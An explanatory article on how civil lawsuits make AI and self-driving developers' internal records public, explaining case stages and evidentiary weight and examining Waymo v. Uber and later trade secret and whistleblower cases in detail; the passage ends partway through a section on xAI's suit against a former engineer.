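# What trade secret and employment lawsuits reveal about the internal practices of AI and self-driving car developers

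## How a lawsuit makes a company's internal records public

Companies that build AI systems and self-driving cars keep most of their internal records private. Civil lawsuits in the United States can make some of those records public, because each side can demand documents from the other and question its people under oath. In the spring of 2026, for instance, a jury in Oakland, California, heard testimony about the personal journal of Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought the lawsuit. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) lists Brockman's journal among the subjects of the three-week trial, along with the OpenAI board's attempt in 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman.

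Material from lawsuits can show outsiders how these companies test their products, guard their information and treat staff who raise concerns. How much of it to believe depends partly on the stage of the case it comes from. The same claim can be an untested accusation one year and sworn testimony two years later, and a reader who does not know the stages of a case will have trouble telling which of the two a news report is quoting.

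### The stages of a civil case

A lawsuit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations and the relief it wants, usually money or an injunction (an order to do something or to stop). According to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, the complaint and nearly all later filings are available through PACER, the federal courts' online records system, unless a judge has sealed them from public view. Anyone can therefore read most complaints before the defendant has responded and before anyone has tested the allegations. A complaint may quote real internal emails, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose which emails to quote and how much of each to include.

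The defendant then generally has 21 days to respond, and one kind of response is an answer. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Civil Actions* explains that an answer in that state's courts admits or denies the factual allegations and may add defenses, such as that the plaintiff sued too late. Federal answers work the same way. The admissions matter because once a company admits an allegation, the plaintiff no longer has to prove it.

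The other usual response is a motion to dismiss. The defendant may argue that the court has no jurisdiction, that the plaintiff has not suffered the kind of harm required to sue, or that the complaint fails to state a claim the law recognizes. To rule on that last argument, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If they would not, the case ends in a dismissal on the pleadings. If they would, the case goes on, but the judge has not found any of the allegations to be true.

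Next comes discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answers. Lawyers also take depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before trial and their answers are recorded in a transcript or on video. Most of the internal material in a case usually changes hands during discovery, but the public sees very little of it at the time. U.S. Courts tells journalists that they have no right to attend depositions, that no judge is present, and that evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record. A protective order often also limits who may see the exchanged material.

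Discovery material mostly becomes public when someone files it in court. A lawyer who asks a judge to order more documents or dismiss a claim attaches emails and transcript pages to the motion, which goes into the case file. So the documents that become public are those that supported a lawyer's argument. A detailed email about how a company tests its cars can stay in a law firm's database indefinitely if it doesn't bear on the dispute.

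After discovery, one or both sides often move for summary judgment, which lets the judge decide all or part of the case without a trial if no dispute of fact requires one and the law clearly favors one side. For an outsider, these filings can be the most informative part of the file short of trial, because each side attaches its best evidence and attacks the other's. The judge does not decide which witnesses to believe, so denying the motion means that a jury could reasonably see the facts either way. A fact that both sides' briefs accept is about as reliable as anything in the case.

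The vast majority of civil cases end before trial, according to U.S. Courts. At trial, witnesses testify in open court, the opposing lawyer cross-examines them, and lawyers may also introduce deposition testimony. A jury of six to twelve people then decides whether the plaintiff has proved the claims by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that they are more likely true than not. This standard is much less demanding than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal trial. The jury's decision must be unanimous unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The parties can settle at any point before the verdict, even during jury deliberations. Some disputes never go through this process because a contract requires private arbitration.

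### What a trade secret plaintiff has to prove

Lawyers collect the evidence their claim requires, so the kind of suit largely determines which internal records become public. Suits between rival developers mostly rest on trade secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The definition it relies on covers almost any business or technical information, including code, designs and processes (GovInfo, 2021). But the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

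To win a trade secret case, a plaintiff must prove that it possessed a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that the misappropriation caused or threatened damage. Misappropriation broadly means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. JD Supra's *A Clear Need* takes these three requirements from *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings*, a 2020 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

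A trade secret plaintiff must show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, which exposes its own security practices. A developer that accuses a former engineer of taking files has to show how it guarded them, including who had access, what employees signed, and what the systems logged. It usually also has to explain how it knows that the engineer took them, which reveals something about how it monitors its staff. The defendant has good reason to look for gaps in the company's security. Wolters Kluwer's *Trademark case* reports that the Ninth Circuit held in *InteliClear* that a jury should decide whether the plaintiff had made reasonable efforts to protect its system, so the issue can stay in dispute until trial.

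An outsider therefore gets a flattering account of the plaintiff's security from the plaintiff and a hostile one from a competitor, and neither account is an audit. A jury could find the measures reasonable under the statute even if they would not stop a determined thief.

The early file may contain much less about the secret itself. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025, in *Quintara v. Ruifeng*, that the federal act does not require a plaintiff to identify its secrets with reasonable particularity at the start of discovery. California's trade secret statute does, according to Proskauer's *9th Circuit Clarifies DTSA Trade Secret Disclosure Requirements*. Under the federal act, whether the plaintiff has identified its secrets specifically enough is decided at summary judgment or trial, so a complaint can give details about passwords while describing the engineering only vaguely.

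Plaintiffs may now have to put more into evidence. On July 14, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided in *Comet v. XP Power* that the plaintiff must prove that outsiders could not readily have worked out the secret by proper means. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets Were Not* describes how the ruling undid a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had put the burden of proof on the defendant.

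### What a retaliation plaintiff has to prove

A retaliation claim accuses an employer of punishing a worker for reporting unlawful or dangerous conduct, or for refusing to join in it. The main statute for companies in California is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), it protects an employee who discloses information that they have "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The employee can disclose it to a government agency, to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or to a person with authority over the employee, so an email to a manager can qualify.

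Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instructions (2023), the employee must prove that the defendant was the employer, that the employee made the disclosure and had reasonable cause for the belief behind it, and that the employer then fired the employee or took some other adverse action. The employee must also prove that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in that decision and that the employer's conduct was a substantial factor in causing harm. A contributing factor is anything that tends to affect the decision, alone or together with other reasons.

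Section 1102.6 sets out what each side must prove, though courts took nearly twenty years to agree that it does. The California Supreme Court resolved the question in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022). Wallen Lawson, a territory manager at PPG, said that a supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had asked for, so that a store would have to sell it off cheaply. He complained to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled for PPG under an older test, which required Lawson to show that this explanation was a pretext. The California Supreme Court rejected that test for these claims. Justice Kruger wrote that, under section 1102.6, the employee needs to show only by a preponderance of the evidence that retaliation contributed to the decision. The employer must then prove by "clear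 and convincing evidence", a more demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Kruger applied the same test to summary judgment. PPG objected that this would send too many meritless claims to trial. It may well send more claims to trial, both with and without merit, which helps anyone who wants to see internal records.

Under these rules, both the employee and the employer add records about an internal safety complaint to the case file. The employee has to show what the warning was, who received it, and why the belief behind it was reasonable, which means producing the warning and often the test results or incident reports it was based on. To prove that it would have fired the employee anyway, the employer has to produce performance reviews and the messages of the managers who made the decision.

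However, some features of the law distort what these lawsuits make public. Under the Judicial Council of California instructions, employees are not protected for disclosing policies they believe to be "merely unwise." An engineer who thinks a release schedule is reckless has no claim on that ground alone, so the engineer's lawyer will look for a statute or regulation the schedule might violate and describe the worry in those terms in the complaint. The statute also lets employers act against employees who breach trade secret confidentiality, which gives a company a counterargument when the warning included technical data.

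An employee's victory also does not establish that the company broke the law. In *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, decided in December 2025, a California appeals court held that a worker's claim could go forward even though he or she had misread the Equal Pay Act. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* explains that a reasonable belief is enough. By contrast, employees who refused to take part in an activity must show that it really would have violated the law, and a judge has to rule on that.

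Since January 2026, section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, a newer provision, has protected some AI safety staff. It is part of the state's AI transparency law, SB 53, and covers certain employees of "frontier developers", the companies that train the largest models, when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The burdens of proof match those of section 1102.6 (FindLaw, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, and that the law leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing. Still, a suit under this section would involve evidence about the danger itself, which would probably include the company's own risk assessments.

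### How much weight each kind of record can bear

How far to trust a statement in a court file depends mostly on who has had a chance to challenge it.

| Kind of record | Who has tested it | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint | Nobody | What one side asserts, and where to look for evidence |
| Contemporaneous document, such as an email, log or memo | The other side can dispute whether it is genuine and what it means | What somebody wrote at the time, though not that it was true |
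| Deposition | Lawyers for both sides can question the witness under oath, with no judge present | One person's sworn account, usually in excerpts that a party chose to file |
| Trial testimony after cross-examination | The opposing lawyer, in front of the judge and jury | One person's account at its most tested; the jury may still have disbelieved it |
| Judicial finding, by a judge or jury | The judge or jury, after hearing both sides | A fact settled between the parties, subject to appeal and only on the question that the court had to decide |

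The table's order is approximate. A message that an engineer sent the morning after a failed test may be better evidence about the test than the same engineer's testimony three years later, after long sessions with the company's lawyers. Messages can also mislead, because people joke, exaggerate, and write to impress their bosses. A document and cross-examined testimony that agree are much stronger evidence together than either is alone. Findings are the strongest evidence, but most cases end without any, so most of what lawsuits reveal about safety practices falls somewhere in the middle of the table.

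### What each way of ending a case decides

When a judge dismisses a lawsuit on the pleadings, the company wins, but the ruling does not establish whether the allegations are true, because the judge only assumed they were. Summary judgment goes a little further because it rests on evidence, but it settles only facts the parties could not seriously dispute.

A full trial can also end without resolving the accusations. Musk accused OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, in essence of turning a nonprofit he had helped fund into a moneymaking business. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so they did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers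 accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk vowed to appeal.

The testimony is sworn, cross-examined and public, and readers can weigh it as such. The Daily Journal observed that in the end none of it mattered, which is right about who won. Readers cannot cite the verdict as proof that OpenAI kept to its mission or abandoned it, because a true claim can still fail if it is filed three years late.

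Even a verdict on the merits covers only the questions that the judge put to the jury. The model form for section 1102.5 claims, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection* (2025), has eight questions, and jurors stop at the first answer that defeats the claim. If they decide at question 3 that the employee had no reasonable cause to believe the law was being broken, they never consider why the company fired that person. The completed form is worth finding because it shows where the jury stopped. Proskauer's *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* summarizes a 2024 California appeal that the employer won. The jury had found that whistleblowing contributed to Donald Ververka's firing, but also that the department would have fired him anyway. A report that says only that the employer won omits the first finding, which is the one an overseer would most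 want to know about.

Settlements usually leave the least public record. The parties agree on terms, and the case closes without a judge or jury ruling on what happened. U.S. Courts warns that the evidence, the terms and any payment may remain unavailable to the public, and that often even the fact of a settlement is not on the public record. Even when the amount of a payment leaks, it is weak evidence of whether the claim had merit, because companies settle weak claims to save legal fees and strong ones to keep witnesses from testifying.

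## What discovery in Waymo v. Uber brought out

Waymo v. Uber, filed on February 23, 2017, has made more public about a self-driving car developer than any other trade secret case. Waymo began as a Google project called Chauffeur and, like Google, belongs to Alphabet. It accused Anthony Levandowski, a founding engineer of the project, of copying its confidential designs shortly before he resigned in January 2016. Levandowski then co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck startup. Uber bought Otto that August and put him in charge of its own self-driving program. Waymo alleged that Uber bought Otto to get the designs, many of which concerned lidar, a sensor that measures a car's surroundings with pulses of laser light.

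Uber's lawyers replied that Uber's lidar worked differently and that there was no evidence the files had "ever touched Uber's servers" (Fortune, 2017). Levandowski, whom Waymo did not sue, refused to answer questions, citing his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The lawyers therefore had to work out what he had done from computer forensics, other people's messages and a report that Uber's own lawyers had commissioned before the purchase.

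### What Levandowski downloaded

The most detailed account of the copying is a list of questions for Levandowski that Waymo (2017) filed before trial. Waymo's lawyers expected him to refuse to answer, so they wrote their version of events into the questions. By their account, Levandowski installed software on December 11, 2015, to reach the server that held Chauffeur's hardware designs. He had never used the software in his job and had to look up how to install it. He then downloaded the entire server, more than 14,000 files totaling 9.7 gigabytes, including at least 2 gigabytes about lidar. Three days later he attached a memory card to the laptop for about eight hours. He then reformatted the laptop, which Waymo called an attempt to erase the evidence. In January he exported six more lidar documents to a personal device.

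These are one side's allegations, but others later supported the central ones. In the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019), a federal grand jury charged that Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files on December 11 and moved them to his own laptop on December 14. Witnesses at the civil trial also testified to the 14,000 files, according to Transport Topics' *Uber's Kalanick*.

The 14,000 files cited in nearly every news story are the ones Levandowski copied, and many of them may not have contained trade secrets. The grand jury based its charges on 33 files, 26 from the design server and 7 from Google's shared drive. By the time of the civil trial, Waymo was suing over eight alleged trade secrets. The presiding judge, William Alsup, warned the lawyers not to equate the downloaded files with the trade secrets, since a device could hold many of the files without holding any of the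 secrets.

The episode also shows how Google protected its designs, because Waymo had to prove that it took reasonable security measures. According to the indictment, engineers had to email an administrator for a username and password before they could use the design server. Waymo's lawyers also planned to show that the company monitored its networks and limited sensitive material to people who needed it. Still, The Register's *Laser sauce, cheat code, jam seshs* (2018) recounts that Waymo said it needed many months and a forensic analysis of Google's servers to discover the theft. The company kept good enough records to reconstruct the copying later, but apparently nobody intervened when the head of the lidar team downloaded a whole server that he did not normally use.

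### The report that Uber tried to withhold

To beat Uber, Waymo had to prove that Levandowski took files and also connect those files to Uber. Its best hope of making that connection was a report on Otto that already existed when Waymo sued.

In March 2016, as part of due diligence (a buyer's investigation of a company before acquiring it), lawyers for Uber and Otto hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to find out whether Otto's people had kept confidential information from former employers. The firm interviewed Levandowski and copied his devices. Gizmodo, citing Waymo, reported that the firm collected 1.4 million documents and 176,000 source code files from them. Stroz Friedberg's resulting *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016) is dated August 5 and marked as privileged and for outside lawyers only.

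Waymo learned of the report on March 29, 2017, when defense lawyers mentioned it at a closed conference and said they would withhold it as privileged. Levandowski tried and failed to stop them from disclosing even the basic facts about it required in a list of withheld documents. Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Corley, who handled the discovery disputes, then read the report in private and ordered Uber to produce it. Alsup, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, upheld her decision on June 21 in his *Order Denying Motions for Relief from Judge Corley's Nondispositive Pretrial Order*.

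Uber relied on two kinds of protection. The first was attorney-client privilege, which covers what a client tells a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice. Uber argued that Levandowski's interview qualified because Stroz Friedberg was working for lawyers. Corley found that those lawyers represented Uber and Otto, not Levandowski. He had hired his own attorney, and he had cooperated with the investigation because the deal required it.

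Uber and Levandowski also argued that they had a "common interest" in defending themselves against Waymo. That doctrine lets allies share a privileged document without losing the privilege, but it cannot make an unprivileged document privileged, so it did not help them.

The second protection covers work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Corley found that Uber had given up any such protection by sharing the report's contents with Otto and its founders, Levandowski and Lior Ron. All three were Uber's adversaries at the time, because Uber was investigating them and the results could hurt them. Five attorneys and the president of Stroz Friedberg had sworn that the firm's work was for litigation. Corley gave the attorneys' statements little weight, partly because they all left out the only objective evidence from the time about the work's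 purpose. She also found that the firm's engagement letter, dated "as of March 4, 2016," was most likely finalized on April 11. She wrote that even if the protection had survived, Waymo had a substantial need for parts of the report, including the memo on Levandowski's interview.

Alsup could overturn these rulings only if they were clearly wrong, and he found they were not. Levandowski then went to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. This delayed production until the court rejected his arguments on September 13, less than four weeks before the trial was due to start.

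Outsiders got to read this report because, unusually, the investigators' clients and the people under investigation were on opposite sides of a deal. When a company's lawyers investigate for the company alone and keep the findings to themselves, an opponent usually has a much harder time obtaining them. Most internal reviews of a safety failure are probably done this way.

In the report, the investigators concluded that Levandowski had taken Google's confidential files and opened them while working at Otto, but they could not determine whether any had reached Uber, according to Courthouse News. BuzzFeed News' *Uber's Internal Investigation Into Allegedly Stolen Trade Secrets Was Just Made Public* describes how they also questioned his habit of deleting data and messages, especially once he knew they would examine his devices. Waymo emphasized in a statement, printed in Axios' *The due diligence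 report at center of Waymo-Uber case* (2017), that Uber had known all of this and still paid $680 million for Otto. Uber told BuzzFeed News that the report helped explain why 60 hours of inspections had turned up no Google material at Uber.

Even the price in Waymo's statement is somewhat uncertain. IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* calculated from the deal's terms that the deal was worth at most about $567 million, much of which depended on technical milestones. Ron testified that he ended up making $20,000.

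### Two accounts of the five discs

In March 2016, while the deal was still under negotiation, Levandowski told Uber executives that he had found five discs of Google information. The two accounts of that conversation differ on an important point.

Uber said in a June 2017 written answer to Waymo's questions that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had told Levandowski not to bring any Google information into the company. Levandowski reported shortly afterwards that he had destroyed the discs. Sarah Jeong's report from the trial's third day, *Uber is just too underhanded to play the underdog against Waymo*, describes a less flattering account in a memo from the Stroz Friedberg investigation. According to the memo, Cameron Poetzscher, who handled acquisitions for Uber, told Levandowski to preserve the discs, but Kalanick then contradicted Poetzscher and told Levandowski to "do what he needed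 to do."

Both accounts could be true, since Kalanick may have said both things. The memo deserves somewhat more weight, because investigators wrote it before anyone had sued, while Uber's lawyers drafted the written answer to defend the company. But the memo is secondhand, and Alsup reminded the jurors that people who repeat what others said can get it wrong. He also pointed out that an instruction to destroy the discs could support either side's story, since Uber might have wanted to keep Google's secrets out of the company or to hide that they had come in.

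### What "shortcuts" meant

Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017) reports that in December 2017, after several complaints from Waymo, Uber filed scores of pages of text messages between the two men. Waymo's lawyers showed the most striking ones to the jury two months later. They wanted to prove a motive, and Kalanick's own testimony gave them much of the evidence for one. Reuters' *Kalanick takes the stand in Waymo trial* (2018) reports that he testified that Uber had been lagging and that he had hired Levandowski to catch up.

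According to the Associated Press' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*, Levandowski wrote to Kalanick in February 2016, "I just see this as a race and we need to win," adding that "second place is first looser" [sic]. Kalanick answered "Agreed" 15 seconds later. The Los Angeles Times' *Kalanick tells court he 'wasn't aware' of Uber report* says that on March 1, while the two men were working out the Otto deal, Levandowski texted that they needed to "think through the strategy to take all the shortcuts we can find." It also describes an exchange in which Kalanick wrote "Burn the village" and Levandowski replied "Yup." Kalanick testified that he could not remember what that had meant.

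Levandowski used the word "shortcuts" about strategy, during negotiations over an acquisition that Uber hoped would save it years of work. He did not mention safety or testing in the message. Waymo's lawyers suggested that the shortcut was Waymo's technology. Kalanick said little about the text in court. The message is good evidence that Levandowski wanted to catch up by the fastest available route and was comfortable telling Kalanick so, but it is weak evidence that either of them planned to skip safety tests.

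Another executive's notes on Kalanick's priorities included the line "Cheat codes. Find them, use them." Kalanick testified that he had possibly said this, and defined cheat codes as "elegant solutions to problems that haven't already been thought of," such as Uber's use of its phone app to work out how long cars wait at red lights. Waymo's lawyer suggested that a cheat code lets a player skip a level without doing the work. In the same notes, from April 2016, Kalanick declared that "the golden time is over. It is war time," according to Lincoln Daily News' *Waymo may try to push Uber ex-CEO's buttons in car* (2018). All of this is consistent with a company prepared to steal, but also with an aggressive one whose chief executive liked to talk this way.

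### What the case showed about safety and testing

Levandowski's clearest statement about safety in the trial exhibits is an email he wrote in January 2016, while he still worked at Google. He bypassed his boss, John Krafcik, and complained to Google co-founder Larry Page. "We don't need redundant brakes & steering," he wrote. He argued that the project needed better software and should get it by deploying the first 1,000 cars as soon as possible. He thought part of the team was "afraid to ship."

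A redundant brake is a backup that works if the main one fails, so the disagreement was about how much protection a car needs before it goes on public roads. Jeong reports in *Uber's former head of self-driving cars put safety second* that Krafcik testified that he and Levandowski had "different points of view on safety." Krafcik was the chief executive of the company suing Uber, which is a reason for some caution, but Levandowski's own words in a document from the time support Krafcik's testimony.

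The email does not show what Uber did after hiring him. To learn that, a reader would want Uber's test plans, incident reports and messages from the people running its vehicles. Waymo's claims concerned lidar designs, so its lawyers had little reason to show a jury such records.

Two of the released texts are more directly about testing, and both concern Otto. On February 13, 2016, Levandowski told Kalanick that a truck test had gone well and that "We had a close call but no contact with anyone or anything," according to Business Insider's *Here are the texts between Uber's Travis Kalanick and the fired engineer*. On April 22 he wrote that he had just met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the state's self-driving tests. He said that the city of Palo Alto had been "freaking out" about self-driving truck tests, that the DMV officials had been asked to look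 into it, and that Otto was in the clear.

These messages show that Otto was testing trucks within weeks after Levandowski left Google, that at least one test involved a near miss, and that Uber's chief executive heard about it six months before the purchase closed.

The texts do not show what caused the near miss or what anyone did about it. The only account of what the officials concluded comes from Levandowski.

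After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, Jeong observed that the texts looked even worse than they had at trial. Some of the harshest quotes in circulation did not come from the court file. KQED notes that Levandowski's remark that "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern" comes from a New Yorker article. New York Magazine attributed to him a complaint that Uber had not had "the first death," which he denies making.

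On the plaintiff's side, discovery showed that Chris Urmson, who led Google's project before Krafcik, had warned Google's founders by email that the team had "stopped playing to win" and was "playing to minimize downside." Transport Topics' *Google Emails Show Internal Concern Over Losing Driverless Lead* reports that Urmson was worried about Uber. So the more cautious company also faced internal pressure to go faster.

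### The Jacobs letter

The trial had been due to begin in early December 2017. On November 22, Alsup received a letter from federal prosecutors about Richard Jacobs, a former security manager at Uber whom they had interviewed in a criminal investigation. Jacobs's lawyer had sent Uber a 37-page letter on May 5, demanding compensation and making accusations that seemed relevant to Waymo's case. Nobody had mentioned the lawyer's letter in months of discovery. Uber gave Waymo a copy at 11:54 p.m. on November 24 with almost half the text blacked out, according to a filing by Waymo.

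In the letter, Jacobs's lawyer alleged that Uber had a secret team that stole trade secrets from Waymo and from competitors overseas. The team supposedly kept the material on computers that bypassed Uber's servers and discussed it on Wickr, an app that automatically deletes messages, so that Uber would not have to disclose it in lawsuits. The lawyer also claimed retaliation, writing that Uber had demoted Jacobs and then forced him out because he did not cooperate enough in hiding evidence.

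If true, this would have undermined Uber's main defense, that it had searched its servers for the 14,000 files and found nothing. Angela Padilla, one of Uber's senior lawyers, had testified in a deposition that as far as she recalled the company had looked "everywhere," but a search of the servers would not find files that people had hidden elsewhere.

Jacobs testified on November 28 and stood by the claims that Uber had stolen trade secrets from overseas competitors and concealed the evidence. But he disowned the accusation most important to the case, that the team had stolen secrets from Waymo, and called it "hyperbole." Edward Russo, an analyst whom the letter accused of recruiting sources inside rival companies, denied the accusations against him and testified that stealing trade secrets had never been his role.

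Padilla testified that she had passed the letter to Uber's compliance team, which investigates misconduct, rather than to the lawyers handling Waymo's suit. She denied hiding it and said she had expected a search of her inbox to turn it up. According to a second Courthouse News report, she also called Jacobs an "extortionist" and said Uber had fired him for sending confidential documents to his personal email account. Uber had nonetheless settled his claims in August for $4.5 million and hired him as a consultant on the issues he had raised. As with other settlements, the payment is weak evidence of whether his claims were true.

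Testimony from people other than Jacobs supports the letter's claim that Uber used disappearing messages. Kalanick testified at trial that he and Levandowski had used an app that erases messages after they are read, and two Uber executives testified that Levandowski had asked them to delete their messages with him. It is much less certain that Uber did this to defeat lawsuits, as Jacobs's lawyer claimed. Uber said that its practice showed no wrongdoing and pointed out that Waymo used such apps too.

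At the November hearing, Alsup put the odds at "50-50" that the letter would be very bad for Uber. That remark was not a finding, and within a week he had softened, suggesting that Uber might not be to blame if the agreed search terms had missed the letter. Waymo's lawyer answered that nobody needs a search term to find a document that the head of litigation already has. Alsup asked John Cooper, a special master (an outside lawyer whom a judge appoints to help with a case), whether Uber should have produced the letter, and Cooper concluded that it should have.

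Alsup also postponed the trial to February and gave Waymo more time to investigate. The extra discovery seems to have produced less than Waymo hoped. On January 4, Corley (2018) noted in *Discovery Order* that after several weeks of it, including many depositions, Waymo could not identify any particular relevant information that Uber's redactions might be hiding.

Some of the employees accused in the letter later sued Jacobs for defamation, though their complaint alone does not show that the letter was false.

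### What Judge Alsup decided

Alsup addressed most of these disputes together on January 30, 2018, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations Re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018). He decided what the jury could hear and did not rule on whether Uber had stolen anything.

Alsup agreed with Cooper that Uber should have produced the Jacobs letter, but he barred Waymo from using it to prove the letter's allegations because it was hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered as evidence that it is true. Lawyers could use the letter only to challenge Jacobs if he testified differently. Waymo could still present evidence, from proper witnesses, that Uber had gathered technical information about Waymo's cars and had used disappearing messages. Alsup excluded evidence that Uber had watched other competitors because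 it had too little to do with Waymo's claims. The jury would therefore probably never hear the allegation that Jacobs had backed under oath.

Alsup was harsher about the five discs, finding that Uber had violated a court order by not disclosing their destruction in time. Uber had blamed the delay on an overly broad claim of privilege, and Alsup called this carelessness "suspiciously convenient." He planned to tell the jurors about the violation and let them decide whether to hold it against Uber.

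Alsup also considered whether Uber had destroyed evidence it should have preserved. A party must start preserving evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and Alsup found that Uber had actually foreseen this one in January 2016, when it began acquiring Otto. By February the parties to the deal had signed terms that protected Levandowski and others if Waymo brought "super duper litigation" over certain "Bad Acts," including trade secret theft. Uber's lawyers had earlier argued that the company expected the suit, because that helped them claim privilege. When Waymo accused Uber of destroying evidence, they argued the opposite, in what Alsup called "a performance deserving of an Academy Award."

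Uber did not dispute that evidence was permanently lost, including hundreds of text messages among Levandowski, Ron, Kalanick and Nina Qi, who worked on the acquisition. The public has seen only messages that survived, and nobody can say how representative they are. Alsup saw "considerable ground" for Waymo to argue that Uber had meant to deprive it of the evidence, but he postponed that question until Waymo had presented its case at trial.

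Alsup also criticized Waymo in the order. He wrote that it had "whined — often without good reason — at every turn," and raised the possibility that it was attacking Uber's character because it could not prove its case. He added that lawyers on both sides had told half-truths. These comments are a reason to be cautious about Waymo's filings, which supply many of the most quotable descriptions of Uber's conduct.

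### How the cases ended

The trial began on February 5, 2018, and the companies settled four days later. Uber gave Waymo about 0.34 percent of its equity, worth roughly $245 million at the valuation they used, and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its self-driving hardware or software. Waymo had been seeking $1.8 billion. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expressed regret about how the company had handled the matter but said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber. The jury never decided whether Uber had received trade secrets, and Alsup never had to rule on whether it destroyed evidence on purpose.

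In March 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of the 33 criminal counts against him, admitting that he had taken an internal document that tracked Chauffeur's progress. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison that August, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun serving the sentence. The plea establishes that Levandowski stole a trade secret from Google, but not whether Uber received or used one. The grand jury had not charged Uber.

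The main statements about Uber therefore have very different support:

| Statement about Uber | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| It foresaw Waymo's lawsuit from January 2016 and had a duty to preserve evidence | Finding by Alsup, made only to apply the rule on lost evidence |
| It broke a court order by failing to disclose the destruction of the five discs in time | Finding by Alsup |
| It should have produced the Jacobs letter | Conclusion of the special master, with which Alsup agreed |
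| Its executives knew before the purchase that Levandowski had held Google information | Uber's own written answer and the Stroz Friedberg investigation |
| Its chief executive saw self-driving cars as a race that Uber had to win | Text messages, which Kalanick did not deny |
| Its chief executive used disappearing messages with Levandowski | Kalanick's sworn testimony |
| It stole secrets from overseas competitors | Allegation that Jacobs repeated under oath; no court ruled on it |
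| It destroyed evidence in order to keep it from Waymo | Allegation that Alsup left undecided |
| It used Waymo's trade secrets in its cars | Allegation that Uber denied and no jury decided |

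## Trade secret suits since 2019 and what they show about internal security

AI and self-driving companies have kept suing over departing engineers since Waymo v. Uber, but the later cases have put much less evidence on the public record. Several settled, and the most prominent one ended before discovery could reach the company that allegedly benefited. Most of the information about security in these cases comes from complaints, in which companies describe how they limit access to code, watch for copying and handle people who leave. The exception is the criminal trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, where a jury heard evidence about these practices and the defense challenged it.

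### What Zoox and Cao admitted

Tesla filed two of these suits in March 2019. In one, it accused the robotaxi startup Zoox and four former Tesla employees of taking documents about warehouses and logistics. Zoox settled in April 2020. It acknowledged that some of its hires from Tesla had Tesla documents on shipping, receiving and warehouse procedures when they joined, and said it regretted their actions. It also paid an undisclosed sum and agreed to an audit to ensure that no one there still had or used Tesla's information. The admission was narrow, since the documents were not about self-driving technology.

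In the other suit, Tesla accused Guangzhi Cao, an engineer on its Autopilot driver-assistance system, of taking source code before he joined the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Cao admitted in a 2019 court filing that he had uploaded Autopilot source code to his personal iCloud account while he worked at Tesla. He denied stealing it and said he had tried to remove Tesla's files before he left. The case settled in 2021. Tesla had not sued Xpeng, which denied any wrongdoing. Cao's admission is good evidence that a Tesla engineer could move core source code to a personal account in 2018, but it doesn't show that the code went any further.

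Two similar suits from 2025 accuse former employees of taking company files. In June, Tesla sued Proception, a robotics startup, and its founder, a former engineer on Tesla's Optimus robot. Tesla alleged that he had put confidential files about robotic hands on two personal smartphones and founded Proception within a week of leaving. In September, Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former Scale employee. Scale alleged that he had taken more than 100 documents about its customers. A Mercor co-founder replied that the man had told Mercor about old files in a personal Google Drive, and that Mercor had never opened them and had offered to have them destroyed. The companies seem to disagree about whether Mercor wanted the files, but neither appears to dispute that he left Scale with them.

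### xAI's account of its own security

xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, described its security in more detail when it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, on August 28, 2025. The measures listed in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) include background checks, security training, encrypted devices, a dedicated security team and compliance with SOC 2, a standard that outside auditors check. xAI called these practices "industry standard" and in some cases "industry leading."

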